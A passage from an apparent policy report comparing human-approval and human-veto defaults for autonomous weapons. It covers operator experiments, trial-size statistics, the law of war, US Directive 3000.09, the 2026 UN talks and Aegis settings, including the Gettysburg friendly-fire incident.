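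This doesn't show that the designs are equally good or that a weapon's operators need no particular background, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference. A reader should check the confidence interval, the range of differences that would fit the data. If it runs from veto being 15 points better to 15 points worse, the experiment has settled very little.

Later Air Force work suggests that testing the strike decision alone would miss some errors. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes experiments in which people assigned jobs to drones and then rerouted them. People were faster at both tasks when the software did a similar share of each, and performed worse when it did most of one and little of the other. A second experiment with a heavier workload gave further evidence of mode errors. An operator who must approve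 every route but can only veto strikes might likewise forget which action the weapon will take without approval.

### Why weapon crews may behave differently

In the MIT experiment, a red message and a sound alerted participants whenever a target came off the list, so they had to act in time on a clear order. Real software errors come with no such alert, and an operator would have to notice that a supposed launcher is a bus, which is much harder.

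The wrong targets were also common. The busy mission nominally included three chances to hit a cancelled target, with 19 targets on the original list. Because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a test with many wrong targets will make operators look more reliable than they will be in service, and this overestimate may be largest for a veto design.

The missions lasted half an hour and ran at about four times real speed, so no operator had to stay alert through a long, uneventful shift. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better-trained people might have performed quite differently. All the drone experiments described here date from 2013 or earlier, and operators may also trust today's recognition software differently.

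These studies give good reason to test different veto window lengths, mission paces and screen layouts, because each of these factors changed how people performed. None of the studies gives a rate of wrongful strikes that a procurement officer could apply to a real weapon.

### How to run an adequate test

Each operator should use both designs, so that individual strengths and weaknesses largely cancel out. In the MIT experiment, only three people used each version, so one careless participant could have made a version look dangerous. Half the operators should start with approval and half with veto, so that practice doesn't favour either design.

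The two designs should differ only in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the veto window lasts 20 seconds, an approval request should also expire after 20 seconds. The screens should show the same evidence, and a yes should take as much effort as a no. The targets should be equally hard in both halves of the test, but operators should not be able to recognise them the second time. Mitchell and colleagues used an easily copied method, in which they mirrored and rotated their maps and renamed the targets between missions.

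An operator who tests the veto design in the morning and the approval design in the afternoon may still expect the weapon to fire by itself. Leaving several days between the two halves of the test and retraining the operators should reduce this. If operators still confuse the designs, they may also confuse the modes of any weapon that offers both.

The people in the test should be the crews who will use the weapon, with the training they will actually receive. They should work under these conditions:

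- **Realistic wrong targets.** The test team should use errors that the software really makes, at roughly the rate it makes them, and should know the right answer to every case.
- **Long quiet periods.** Some wrong targets should appear after hours in which nothing has happened, including near the end of a night watch.
- **Sudden rushes.** Several proposals should arrive together, some of them wrong.
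- **Degraded links.** Messages should arrive late, get lost or travel in only one direction, and the team should record whether the weapon follows its lost-link rule.
- **Unannounced faults.** Operators should know that faults may occur but not when. The team might feed the screen an old image, give every drone the same recognition error, or have headquarters change the mode.
- **Different time limits.** The team should test the shortest veto window that the weapon will use in service, as well as a comfortable one.

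The test should include some targets that become clear only gradually, so that operators have to decide when to intervene. Dekker and Woods studied this decision in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Controllers, pilots and dispatchers worked under the rules of a future system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths. A controller who steps in early may interrupt a flight that would have been fine, while one who waits has less time to fix a real problem. Weapon operators face the same dilemma, so the team should record when each operator intervened and what the evidence showed at that moment.

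For each design, the team should publish separate counts of correct strikes, wrongful strikes, missed strikes and correct decisions not to strike. A single score like MIT's hides how the testers weighed one error against another, and whoever is accountable for the weapon should make that judgement. The team should also count every method of stopping a strike.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a supplier reports 300 independent trials without a wrongful strike. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The result therefore rules out rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not rates below that. For any test with no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate 95 per cent upper limit on the rate.

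| Wrongful strikes in the test | Highest true rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 in 15 | 18% |
| 0 in 100 | 3% |
| 0 in 300 | 1% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 in 3,000 | 0.1% |

The reviewer has to ask what counted as a trial. If the supplier's 300 trials were 300 proposed strikes, and only 15 of those were on wrong targets, the operators had 15 chances to let a wrong one through. According to the table, they could then still miss 18 per cent of wrong targets, even though the supplier's claim of no wrongful strikes in 300 trials would be true.

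The trials also have to be independent, and trials with the same person usually aren't, because a careless operator tends to be careless repeatedly. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per operator and r measures how alike one operator's results are. If r is 0.1, for example, 300 trials divided among ten operators count as only about 77 independent trials, and a clean record is still compatible with a true rate of almost 4 per cent. With 100 operators doing three trials each, the 300 count as 250, and the limit falls to 1.2 per cent. Recruiting more operators is therefore better than giving a few of them more trials.

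Comparing two designs takes more trials than testing one. The following numbers would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

| Wrong targets struck (better design / worse design) | Wrong targets needed for each design |
|---|---|
| 10% / 30% | About 60 |
| 10% / 20% | About 200 |
| 1% / 2% | About 2,300 |

These figures assume independent trials. They can be lower if the same operators judge matched targets in both designs, because each operator is then compared with themselves.

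A programme that wants to show that a veto design is no worse than an approval design should decide before the test how much worse would be acceptable. Otherwise, the easiest way to find "no significant difference" is to run a test that is too small. If both designs truly let 10 per cent of wrong targets through, the test needs about 445 wrong targets per design to rule out the veto design being more than five percentage points worse.

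Realistic error rates make the test longer. If one proposal in 200 is wrong, operators have to judge 40,000 proposals to see 200 wrong ones. At 20 seconds each, that is about 222 hours per design. Forty operators working about 11 hours each could cover both designs.

Testing alertness on long watches takes longer still. With one wrong target per eight-hour watch, 200 wrong targets require 1,600 hours per design. Forty operators could do this by standing five watches with each design, or two working weeks per person. That is a lot for a small programme but reasonable for one that plans to buy thousands of weapons.

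A smaller programme could run two kinds of test. A short test with many wrong targets would measure whether alert operators can recognise errors, and a limited number of full watches would show how far their performance drops when errors are rare. The team shouldn't pool the results, because the short test would contribute most of the trials and make the average look too good.

These results apply only to the software version the operators used. If the supplier retrains the recognition software, the new version may make different mistakes, and the crews may have learned to look for the old ones. The test team should keep a set of wrong targets that the supplier has never seen, and use it to repeat at least the short test after each major update.

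## Check the design against law, policy and doctrine

A weapon that does well in tests may still be illegal or violate its own country's policy. Some of the relevant practice predates autonomous weapons, because commanders have long had to decide when their troops may fire without asking permission.

### Older orders with a built-in default

An air-defence crew usually works under one of three weapons control orders, which its headquarters can change at any time:

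| Order | What the crew may fire at | An aircraft that nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | Hold fire |
| Weapons tight | Aircraft positively identified as hostile | Hold fire |
| Weapons free | Aircraft not positively identified as friendly | May fire |

Weapons hold is close to an approval design, since every shot outside self-defence needs an order. An unidentified aircraft may be fired on under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Approval and veto designs differ in what happens when the operator doesn't answer, so a commander has to settle both questions. An approval design under weapons free still needs the operator's approval for each shot, but the operator may approve firing on an unidentified aircraft. Under weapons tight, a veto design fires unless the operator vetoes it, but only at aircraft it has identified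 as hostile.

Under weapons tight, an order to fire only at targets identified as hostile, the safety of a veto design depends on what counts as identification. A human crew applies written criteria and can call someone when the evidence conflicts, whereas software compares a score with a threshold. In 2003 Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile. Weapons tight does little good after a mistake like that, because the aircraft then counts as an identified enemy.

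The US Navy uses a veto to supervise human commanders. Under "command by negation", the officer in charge of a group of ships delegates tasks such as air defence or hunting submarines to subordinate commanders. They report what they intend to do and act on their own judgement unless their superior stops them. The Navy developed the practice during the Cold War, when it expected missile attacks too large and fast for one admiral to direct the defence.

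Like a veto design, the practice lets action go ahead unless someone objects, because one person can't make every decision in time. But when the admiral says nothing, an officer has still judged the target, whereas perhaps nobody has when the operator of a veto weapon says nothing. An uneasy officer can also hold fire and ask. Two drones with the same software may make the same mistake at the same moment, which two officers are unlikely to do. Admirals often veto plans, so they have minutes or hours to think, while a weapon's operator may have seconds.

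A closer equivalent to command by negation would be an approval design in which one person approves each strike and a superior can overrule them. Although command by negation is a good precedent for delegating to people, it is therefore a weak precedent for a machine that fires when nobody answers.

### What the law asks of an attack

The law of war mentions neither design. Its duties fall on people and states, "not on machines", as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) puts it. (The GGE is a group of government experts that has been negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, at the UN.) Three rules matter most for the choice between approval and veto:

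- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects.
- **Proportionality.** They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to check what the target is.

In the truck example, distinction depends on whether the truck is a rocket launcher. Proportionality depends on who is nearby and on the launcher's military value. Precautions may require someone to look again before the strike.

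Either design can help with distinction if the operator sees evidence unfiltered by the software. Proportionality is harder to hand over to software, because the value of a target depends on the commander's plans. A launcher about to fire on a town matters more than one that has run out of rockets, though the two look the same on camera. An operator who approves each strike can weigh the target's value. In a veto design, if the operator doesn't respond to a proposal, the strike goes ahead based only on a judgement somebody made before launch.

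A judgement made before launch tends to weigh the expected harm across all targets together, so it can miss one strike that is much riskier than the rest. Suppose a commander sends weapons against 20 launchers and expects two civilian deaths in all, which might be proportionate for the mission as a whole. If nearly all of that risk comes from one launcher parked beside a clinic, an operator who looked at that strike separately might refuse it.

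Some targets also change their legal status. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars, because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike. This distinction is a sensible guide for choosing a default. If a target is lawful only because of its current use, a person needs to look at it shortly before the strike.

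### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take precautions and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Britain and China are parties to the treaty. Customary law imposes similar duties on the United States, Israel and Turkey, which are not parties.

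This duty doesn't clearly favour either design, because an operator can stop an attack by vetoing it or by not approving it. Once the attack has been approved or the time for a veto has passed, either weapon needs an abort function if anyone is to act on new information.

The duty applies when a problem "becomes apparent", and fewer problems become apparent if nobody is looking. But a commander can't escape the law by not looking, because the duty to do everything feasible to check the target still applies. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones. Taking another look is plainly feasible with 14.5 minutes of fuel left above a parked launcher, but much less is feasible in the 13.6 seconds before a missile gets too close to a ship. The legal case for striking without a human check is therefore weakest for weapons like the truck-hunting drone, whose twenty-second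 limit somebody simply chose.

The law has never required that every weapon be recallable. Artillery is legal, although a shell cannot be recalled once fired. Participants in the final session of the UN experts, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, disagreed about what the law does require. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of part of that session, records a long argument over an Irish proposal. The proposal would have had people judge whether a use of the weapon was lawful and "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the weapon was operating.

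Singapore objected that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would be impossible in air defence when threats arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack, although onboard software still could.

Norway replied that the proposal didn't require constant control. It read the proposal to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, a person must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. A decision before activation may be enough, but not always, because constant care under Article 57 requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished care from capacity, arguing that a diligent commander could satisfy a rule that required only care, whatever the weapon could do.

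Norway's reading seems the most useful for a weapons reviewer, who can turn it into a list of events that could make a strike unlawful between the last human decision and impact. For example, a bus might pull up, the crew might surrender, or a ceasefire might begin. For each event, the reviewer can ask who or what would detect it and whether they could still stop the weapon. Finland's onboard software might recognise a bus, but it won't receive news of a ceasefire unless someone can contact it.

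#### One attack or many

The answer also depends on what counts as one attack. If each strike is a separate attack, a weapon with a veto design may carry out an attack that no human has considered. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander's decision to launch may cover every strike in it.

States disagree about whether a human must make a determination for each use of a weapon. Israel told the experts it was concerned about wording that might require one "in each specific use". In the United Nations transcript, the ICRC takes a middle position, in which people need not always control the weapon directly but must control its effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". A programme can make the disagreement matter less by keeping missions small. Judging the mission is nearly the same as judging the strikes if a weapon may strike two tanks in one valley in the next ten minutes,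 but very different if it may strike anything that resembles a tank across a province for a day.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy doesn't generally require a human to approve each strike. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the judgment can come before launch. A commander who knows the area, the enemy and the weapon's limits could in principle satisfy the directive by deciding to activate the weapon.

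The directive's main control on veto designs is senior review. An autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development from the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

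| Weapon | Category in the 2023 text | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Truck-hunting drone with approval | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| The same drone with a veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The same drone with no operator | Autonomous | Yes |
| Ship's gun against incoming missiles, with a crew able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

The ship's gun is exempt from review because the directive excludes supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks. The exemption covers strikes on objects but not on people. It matches the time budgets fairly well, since the case for firing by default is strongest for such defences. But exempt weapons can still be dangerous, and both Patriot and Phalanx, the shipboard gun, have hit their own side while defending against missiles.

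A Defense Department official told NOTUS that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the directive's position is that autonomous capabilities have always had a human operator in the loop. However, the 2023 text does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how a weapon that picks its own targets can be approved.

The official's statement could still be accurate if turning the weapon on counts as the critical decision. A legislator who hears that a human is always in the loop should ask whether that human approves each strike or only the mission.

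### The ordered revision and the defence bill

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision, so anyone applying the 2023 text should confirm that it is still in force. If there is a newer edition, the most important things to check are whether it keeps the phrase about human judgement, whether it still requires senior review of veto designs for attack, and how far it exempts defensive weapons.

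People who know the policy disagree about how worrying a revision would be. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. He wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. Horowitz, who was responsible for the previous update, told NOTUS he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

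The office that buys these weapons may soon change too. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials aim to have it working by October 2027 and planned to discuss its proposed purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. A programme could begin under one office and finish under another, so its staff have good reason to record why they chose its default.

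Congress has been considering its own rules in the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The Senate version would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon would have to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it, and any final law may differ.

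The Senate text doesn't define appropriate human judgement. As written, it would make the directive's central phrase harder for a president to remove, but it wouldn't require the Pentagon to choose approval over veto. The incident reports might matter more in practice, because legislators who learned of a Patriot-style misidentification before anyone died could ask about it while there was still time to fix the software.

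### Britain, China and Israel

The governments' statements at the UN session show how they would divide the work between people and machines:

| State | Where it wants human involvement | What it objected to |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A responsible chain of command, an assessment of expected effects, and limits on civilian harm | A fixed requirement that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner" |
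| Britain | Judging the anticipated effects and choosing the controls | Focusing on who is responsible at one point in the weapon's life |
| China | Control of the weapon's effects | Listing limits on duration and area as measures of control |
| Israel | Design, settings, planning and activation | A human determination for each use |

None of the four asked for human approval of every strike.

Britain wanted the text to say "control and human judgment" instead of "human judgment and control". In the new order, "human" describes the judgment but not necessarily the control. In the United Nations transcript, the British delegate calls human mechanisms "only one facet" of the controls a weapon may need. A geographical limit in the software would be another. Norway was very sceptical of the change because it thinks people must be able to direct and limit the weapon as well as make the legal judgments.

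China sounds stricter than Britain only in its general statements about human control. The Chinese delegate called human control a core element and preferred the original word order, but argued that limits on duration and area were too restrictive and that developers should include deactivation "as needed". In a 2018 paper for the same talks, China described the weapons of concern narrowly, listing among their features that nobody can stop them once they have started. A veto design with a working link would fall outside that description.

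Israel said that existing law is enough for any weapon with autonomous functions, and that the text should focus on whether a weapon's use is lawful, not on how people decide. That position does not rule out a weapon like Harpy, which the Israeli company IAI sells as fully autonomous.

The American delegation gave the most detail about stopping a strike. It proposed measures "to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", but only as far as feasible. Under that wording, a supplier could leave out the abort function if it were impracticable, and a reviewer would have to ask whether it was impracticable or just expensive.

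### The UN talks in 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decides by consensus, so one government can block a result. The experts adopted their report on 4 September, as the Chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that campaigners following the talks accused leading countries of stalling.

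The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description covers a veto design, which can strike while its operator does nothing, but not a weapon that can strike only after human approval.

The description depends on what a weapon can do. In a United Nations transcript of the closing hours, the Chair explains that neither the purpose of the design nor its main function matters. Patriot therefore counts even when its crew has selected the mode that requires approval, and so does a Mini Harpy sold with both options. It is less clear whether a weapon that requires approval counts if a software update could remove that step.

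The Chair also explained that a weapon can fall outside the description if people have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. It falls within the description if they have only set a class of targets and the weapon finds its members. The US directive draws a similar line, and both are hard to apply to a formation that scatters before the weapon arrives.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out a further problem: the adopted text covers components "operating together", which could include a loose network of sensors and software. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which left out equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it, such as a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. If the adopted text does include loose networks, states might have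 to give targeting software the same legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. That would help with approval designs in particular, because the operator's decision depends on what the software selects to show.

The text calls for less direct control than some states wanted. At an earlier consultation, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, asked delegations whether the law always requires "direct control or oversight during selection and engagement", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. Many answered no. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control don't require constant direct human control or create new legal standards.

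The December 2025 draft called for limits on the number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself. By the last week, the Chair's version had dropped this limit, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it back. Norway argued that if a weapon has to stop for fresh authorisation after, say, three strikes, a software fault can cause at most three wrongful strikes before a person takes another look.

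In November the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it legally binding. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it.

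A procurement officer therefore has no new treaty obligation to meet in 2026, but a weapon bought now may still be in service when one takes effect. A prudent officer would require that the buyer can shorten the weapon's operating period, narrow its target list, cap its strikes and switch it to human approval, all without replacing the hardware.

### Whether the law should require approval

The best argument for requiring approval by law is that it gives commanders a fixed rule. A standard such as "appropriate" human judgement is easiest to relax in the middle of a war, when the pressure to do so is greatest. An approval rule is also easy to test, since an inspector can leave a proposal unanswered and see whether the weapon fires. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the Senate bill's provisions, told NOTUS that "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."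 At the UN session, Sri Lanka made a similar case in legal terms, arguing that machines cannot do the reasoning needed to recognise surrender or judge proportionality, and that allowing "indirect" control creates a loophole.

A hurried operator can satisfy an approval rule by pressing a button without judging anything, and may then take the blame. The rule would also need an exception for ships and bases under missile attack, and much would depend on how broadly lawyers read that exception. An exception for "defence" could cover a drone that hunts missile launchers, because destroying launchers protects the people they might be used against.

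The ICRC avoids both difficulties by making the rule depend on the target. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target description represents people, and it would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not seriously risk unlawful strikes, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. A veto design could still shoot at missiles and tanks without approval for each strike, but someone would have to select any person to be targeted. The proposal gives less protection to civilians near a legitimate target, since a tank parked outside a school is still military by nature.

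People who prefer certified performance argue that if tests show a weapon makes fewer wrongful strikes by itself than with a crew approving each one, a law requiring approval would cause innocent deaths. The argument is serious and may already be right for some missile defences. But if the acceptable rate of wrongful strikes is very low, proving that a weapon meets it takes thousands of independent trials. A certificate also covers only how the weapon performed against the test targets, so it can't show whether destroying a particular launcher next month will be worth the harm to people nearby.

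Others would leave the decision to commanders. Canada told the experts that people should determine how much control a situation requires, and that the control may be direct or indirect, before an attack or during it. A commander could use that freedom to require approval in a town and permit a veto at sea, or misuse it to avoid hiring more operators. Belgium pointed out that even under a draft rule requiring a human to authorise major changes to a weapon's mission, that human could be an employee of the manufacturer. It wanted the text to specify a person operating the system.

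#### The fear of a faster opponent

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any discussion of the policy has to include what adversaries are doing, because US forces will have to respond to their new capabilities. The fear is that a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't.

How much harm waiting for approval does depends on the weapon. Suppose two armies find each other's rocket launchers at the same moment, neither launcher can move in time, and munitions take 60 seconds to arrive. If one side fires immediately and the other side's operator takes 20 seconds to approve, the slower side still fires 40 seconds before its launcher is hit. It would lose its shot only if approval took more than a minute. If the munitions took ten seconds to arrive, the same 20-second wait would mean the launcher was hit before it could fire.

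A veto also isn't necessarily faster than approval when an operator judges each strike. Its main advantage, as the time budgets showed, is that proposals nobody answers still go ahead. More operators would leave fewer proposals unanswered, but an army at war may not have time to train them.

Verification is the harder problem for supporters of a treaty. An inspector can count missiles, but a weapon's default may be a software setting that its owner can change overnight, so a government that accepted an approval rule couldn't be sure that its rivals were following it. That is a reason to doubt that a treaty would hold in a desperate war. It is a weaker reason for a government to abandon the rule for its own forces, since armed forces already follow laws that their enemies break.

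Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans have a central role in decisions about force. If legislators want a person to approve each strike, the term "human judgment" is too loose, because the Pentagon can satisfy it with a decision made before launch. Legislators would need to specify that the weapon holds fire when its operator does not respond, and list the cases in which it may fire anyway.

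## Choose between approval, veto and a mixture

To list the cases in which a weapon may fire without an answer from a human, legislators and procurement officers have to know what harm each default would lead to. A short calculation with invented numbers can compare the defaults and show which facts matter most. It counts outcomes, in line with CNA's advice that governments focus more on reducing inadvertent engagements and less on the process of human control.

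### An illustrative comparison

Let *s* be the chance that the operator judges a proposed target and answers in time over a working link. Let *a* be the chance that an operator who does so lets the target be struck. The chance of a strike is then:

*approval design: sa*

*veto design: sa + (1 − s)*

A good operator has a high *a* for right targets and a low one for wrong targets. If the operator judges equally well in both designs, the veto adds 1 − s to the chance of a strike on every target, right or wrong, because nobody has judged the unanswered targets.

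Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. The link works for 90 per cent of the proposals, and the operator judges 80 per cent of those in time, so s, the share of all proposals judged in time, is 0.72. The operator lets through 95 per cent of the right targets they judge and 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Design | Wrongful strikes | Missed strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 22 | 284 |
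| Veto | 50 | 32 |
| Veto, but holding fire when the link fails | 40 | 122 |
| Veto, with the operator letting through 40% of wrong targets | 57 | 32 |

Compared with approval, the ordinary veto design prevents 252 missed strikes and adds 28 wrongful ones, or nine prevented for each one added. Approval is better if one wrongful strike is worse than nine missed ones. Holding fire when the link fails reduces both numbers but leaves the ratio at nine to one.

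That ratio is the number of right targets for each wrong one among the proposals nobody answered, and s cancels out. A better link or a larger crew changes how many proposals go unanswered, but not which default is better. The software's accuracy matters much more. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, the threshold is 99 missed strikes, and if one in four is wrong, it is three. A supplier who overstates the software's accuracy therefore overstates the case for a veto.

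Equal judgement may be too generous an assumption, since people who only have to object may look less carefully. If the operator lets through 40 per cent of wrong targets under a veto, the threshold falls to about seven. The threshold then also depends on s. With s at 0.95, it would be about three, because the veto would prevent few missed strikes while the weaker judgement affected nearly every target. The drone experiments don't settle whether a veto weakens judgement or by how much, so a programme has to measure this with its own crews.

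### What the comparison leaves out

The calculation uses the same s for right and wrong targets, but confusing targets take longer to judge. Suppose the operator answers in time for 75 per cent of right targets and 45 per cent of wrong ones. The average s is still 0.72, but the veto adds 225 right strikes and 55 wrongful ones, and the threshold drops from nine to about four. A test team should therefore record response times for wrong targets separately.

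The value of s also depends on what else the operator is doing. Search argues that the Air Force should count an operator's spare attention, along with link dropouts, when it assesses how hard a task is for an autonomous aircraft. He describes a pilot who is racing to intercept an enemy fighter and can give an accompanying drone only one command every five minutes. If a 20-second veto window opened at a random moment, that pilot would have about a one in 15 chance of being free during it.

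An average error rate doesn't show how bad the worst mission could be. Fifty wrongful strikes per 1,000 proposals could be spread evenly over time, or could all happen in one afternoon, after years of good results, when every weapon with the same software makes the same mistake. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) argues that an autonomous weapon should be judged by how much damage it can do before a human can intervene, and whether its owner can accept that damage. A cap on the number of strikes limits this damage even if the average stays the same.

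The comparison also treats all wrongful strikes as equally bad, although hitting a wooden decoy only wastes a munition, while hitting a bus kills its passengers. It treats every missed strike as final, although a patrol may find the target again. It assumes that the enemy doesn't respond to the default by jamming or setting out decoys. An unlawful strike also remains unlawful, however favourable the ratio is.

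### Settings chosen in advance by threat

A mixture makes sense when the ratio of right to wrong targets, or the harm from a miss, varies a lot between situations. The weapon's default can be to strike in some situations and to hold fire in others, but somebody has to sort the situations correctly.

Aegis, the system that connects the radar and weapons on more than 80 US warships, sorts them by threat. *Army of None* describes four settings:

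| Setting | What the system does | What a person does | Equivalent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects | Directs each engagement | Human picks the target |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the engagement | Makes the final decision | Approval |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Takes a positive action before firing | Approval |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that fit its parameters | Can stop the engagement | Veto |

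A ship can use several settings at once, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles. The crew programs these settings with if-then rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements (Montgomery, 2019, *Trust in the Machine*). The rules sort objects by position, course, speed, identity, friend-or-foe reply, and whether they are in the air, on the surface or under water.

The ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors start writing these rules months before a deployment. They prepare separate packages for normal conditions and for saturation attacks, and the captain approves them. Only the captain may activate them, unless a written order delegates that power to the officer on watch. When the ship reaches a new region, the crew tests the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether anything ordinary there would make the ship fire.

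A keyed switch disables the weapons by cutting their power. In a simulator demonstration of Auto-Special that Scharre watched, the crew kept the key at red, with the weapons disabled, until a threat appeared and the captain ordered it turned to green. The system fired within seconds, and an officer immediately turned the key back. Because someone had to turn the key before the system could fire, the crew was using a veto setting much like an approval design. The same crew took well under a minute to fire in manual mode, and less than half that time in Semi-Auto.

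#### How these settings fail

A captain can choose the wrong setting for what happens next. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, opens with a fictional destroyer on a peacetime patrol near a Chinese-held reef. Its crew has set Aegis to require permission before firing and turned the key off. Missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit the ship less than five seconds after the call to battle stations, just as its own missiles begin to climb. The story shows how a peacetime setting could lead to the loss of a ship, but not how likely that is.

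The rules can also interact in ways the crew doesn't expect. Operators told Montgomery they distrusted the automatic setting partly because they didn't understand how the rules combined, and partly because coastlines and weather can make radar show objects that don't exist. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, too many to reason through during a watch, so crews have to test each package as a whole.

Sorting by threat also fails when an object gets the wrong label. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after its crew ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says the ship had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The Navy's investigation concluded that the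 captain's decision to shoot was wrong given the information available, so this was a failure of human judgement. It is unclear which Aegis setting the ship was using. But if a rule had allowed automatic fire at cruise missiles, the ship could have fired on the same wrong label without a decision by the captain.

The people on watch didn't know that their friend-or-foe system wasn't working. The Navy later found that a related software fault affected ships across the fleet, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. As a safeguard, the system could switch from human veto to human approval whenever its identification equipment fails. The captain would need a way to override that change, or a faulty receiver could disable the ship's automatic defences during an attack.

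### Approval followed by a chance to abort

Another mixture requires approval before launch and lets the operator abort the strike while the weapon is in flight. An abort can only remove strikes. In the example with 1,000 targets, if operators abort a quarter of the wrongful strikes they have approved and mistakenly abort 2 per cent of the right ones, wrongful strikes fall from 22 to 16 and missed strikes rise from 284 to 297.

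Catching a quarter may be optimistic, because the person who approved a strike usually still sees the same picture and believes the same thing. Someone else often learns of the mistake first. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly symbols on what the ship had labelled a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop. Calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard, according to TWZ.

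In the Aegis simulator, the crew destroyed their own missile within seconds of being told to. An abort function therefore needs a quick way for whoever is likely to spot the error to reach whoever can press the button. On a ship, the carrier's air controllers could have a direct line to the person at the console. But a confused controller could also stop a valid interception, so the ship needs a rule for when the crew may ignore the call.

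### Approval for people and veto for incoming missiles

A programme can also choose the default according to who might die. Boulanin and colleagues report that ethical objections are strongest when autonomous weapons attack people. Even a strict rule requiring human reasoning about every use of force might exempt uninhabited military targets, such as missiles, rockets and drones. The calculation also supports this exemption, since few harmless objects behave like an incoming missile and failing to stop one may kill many people.

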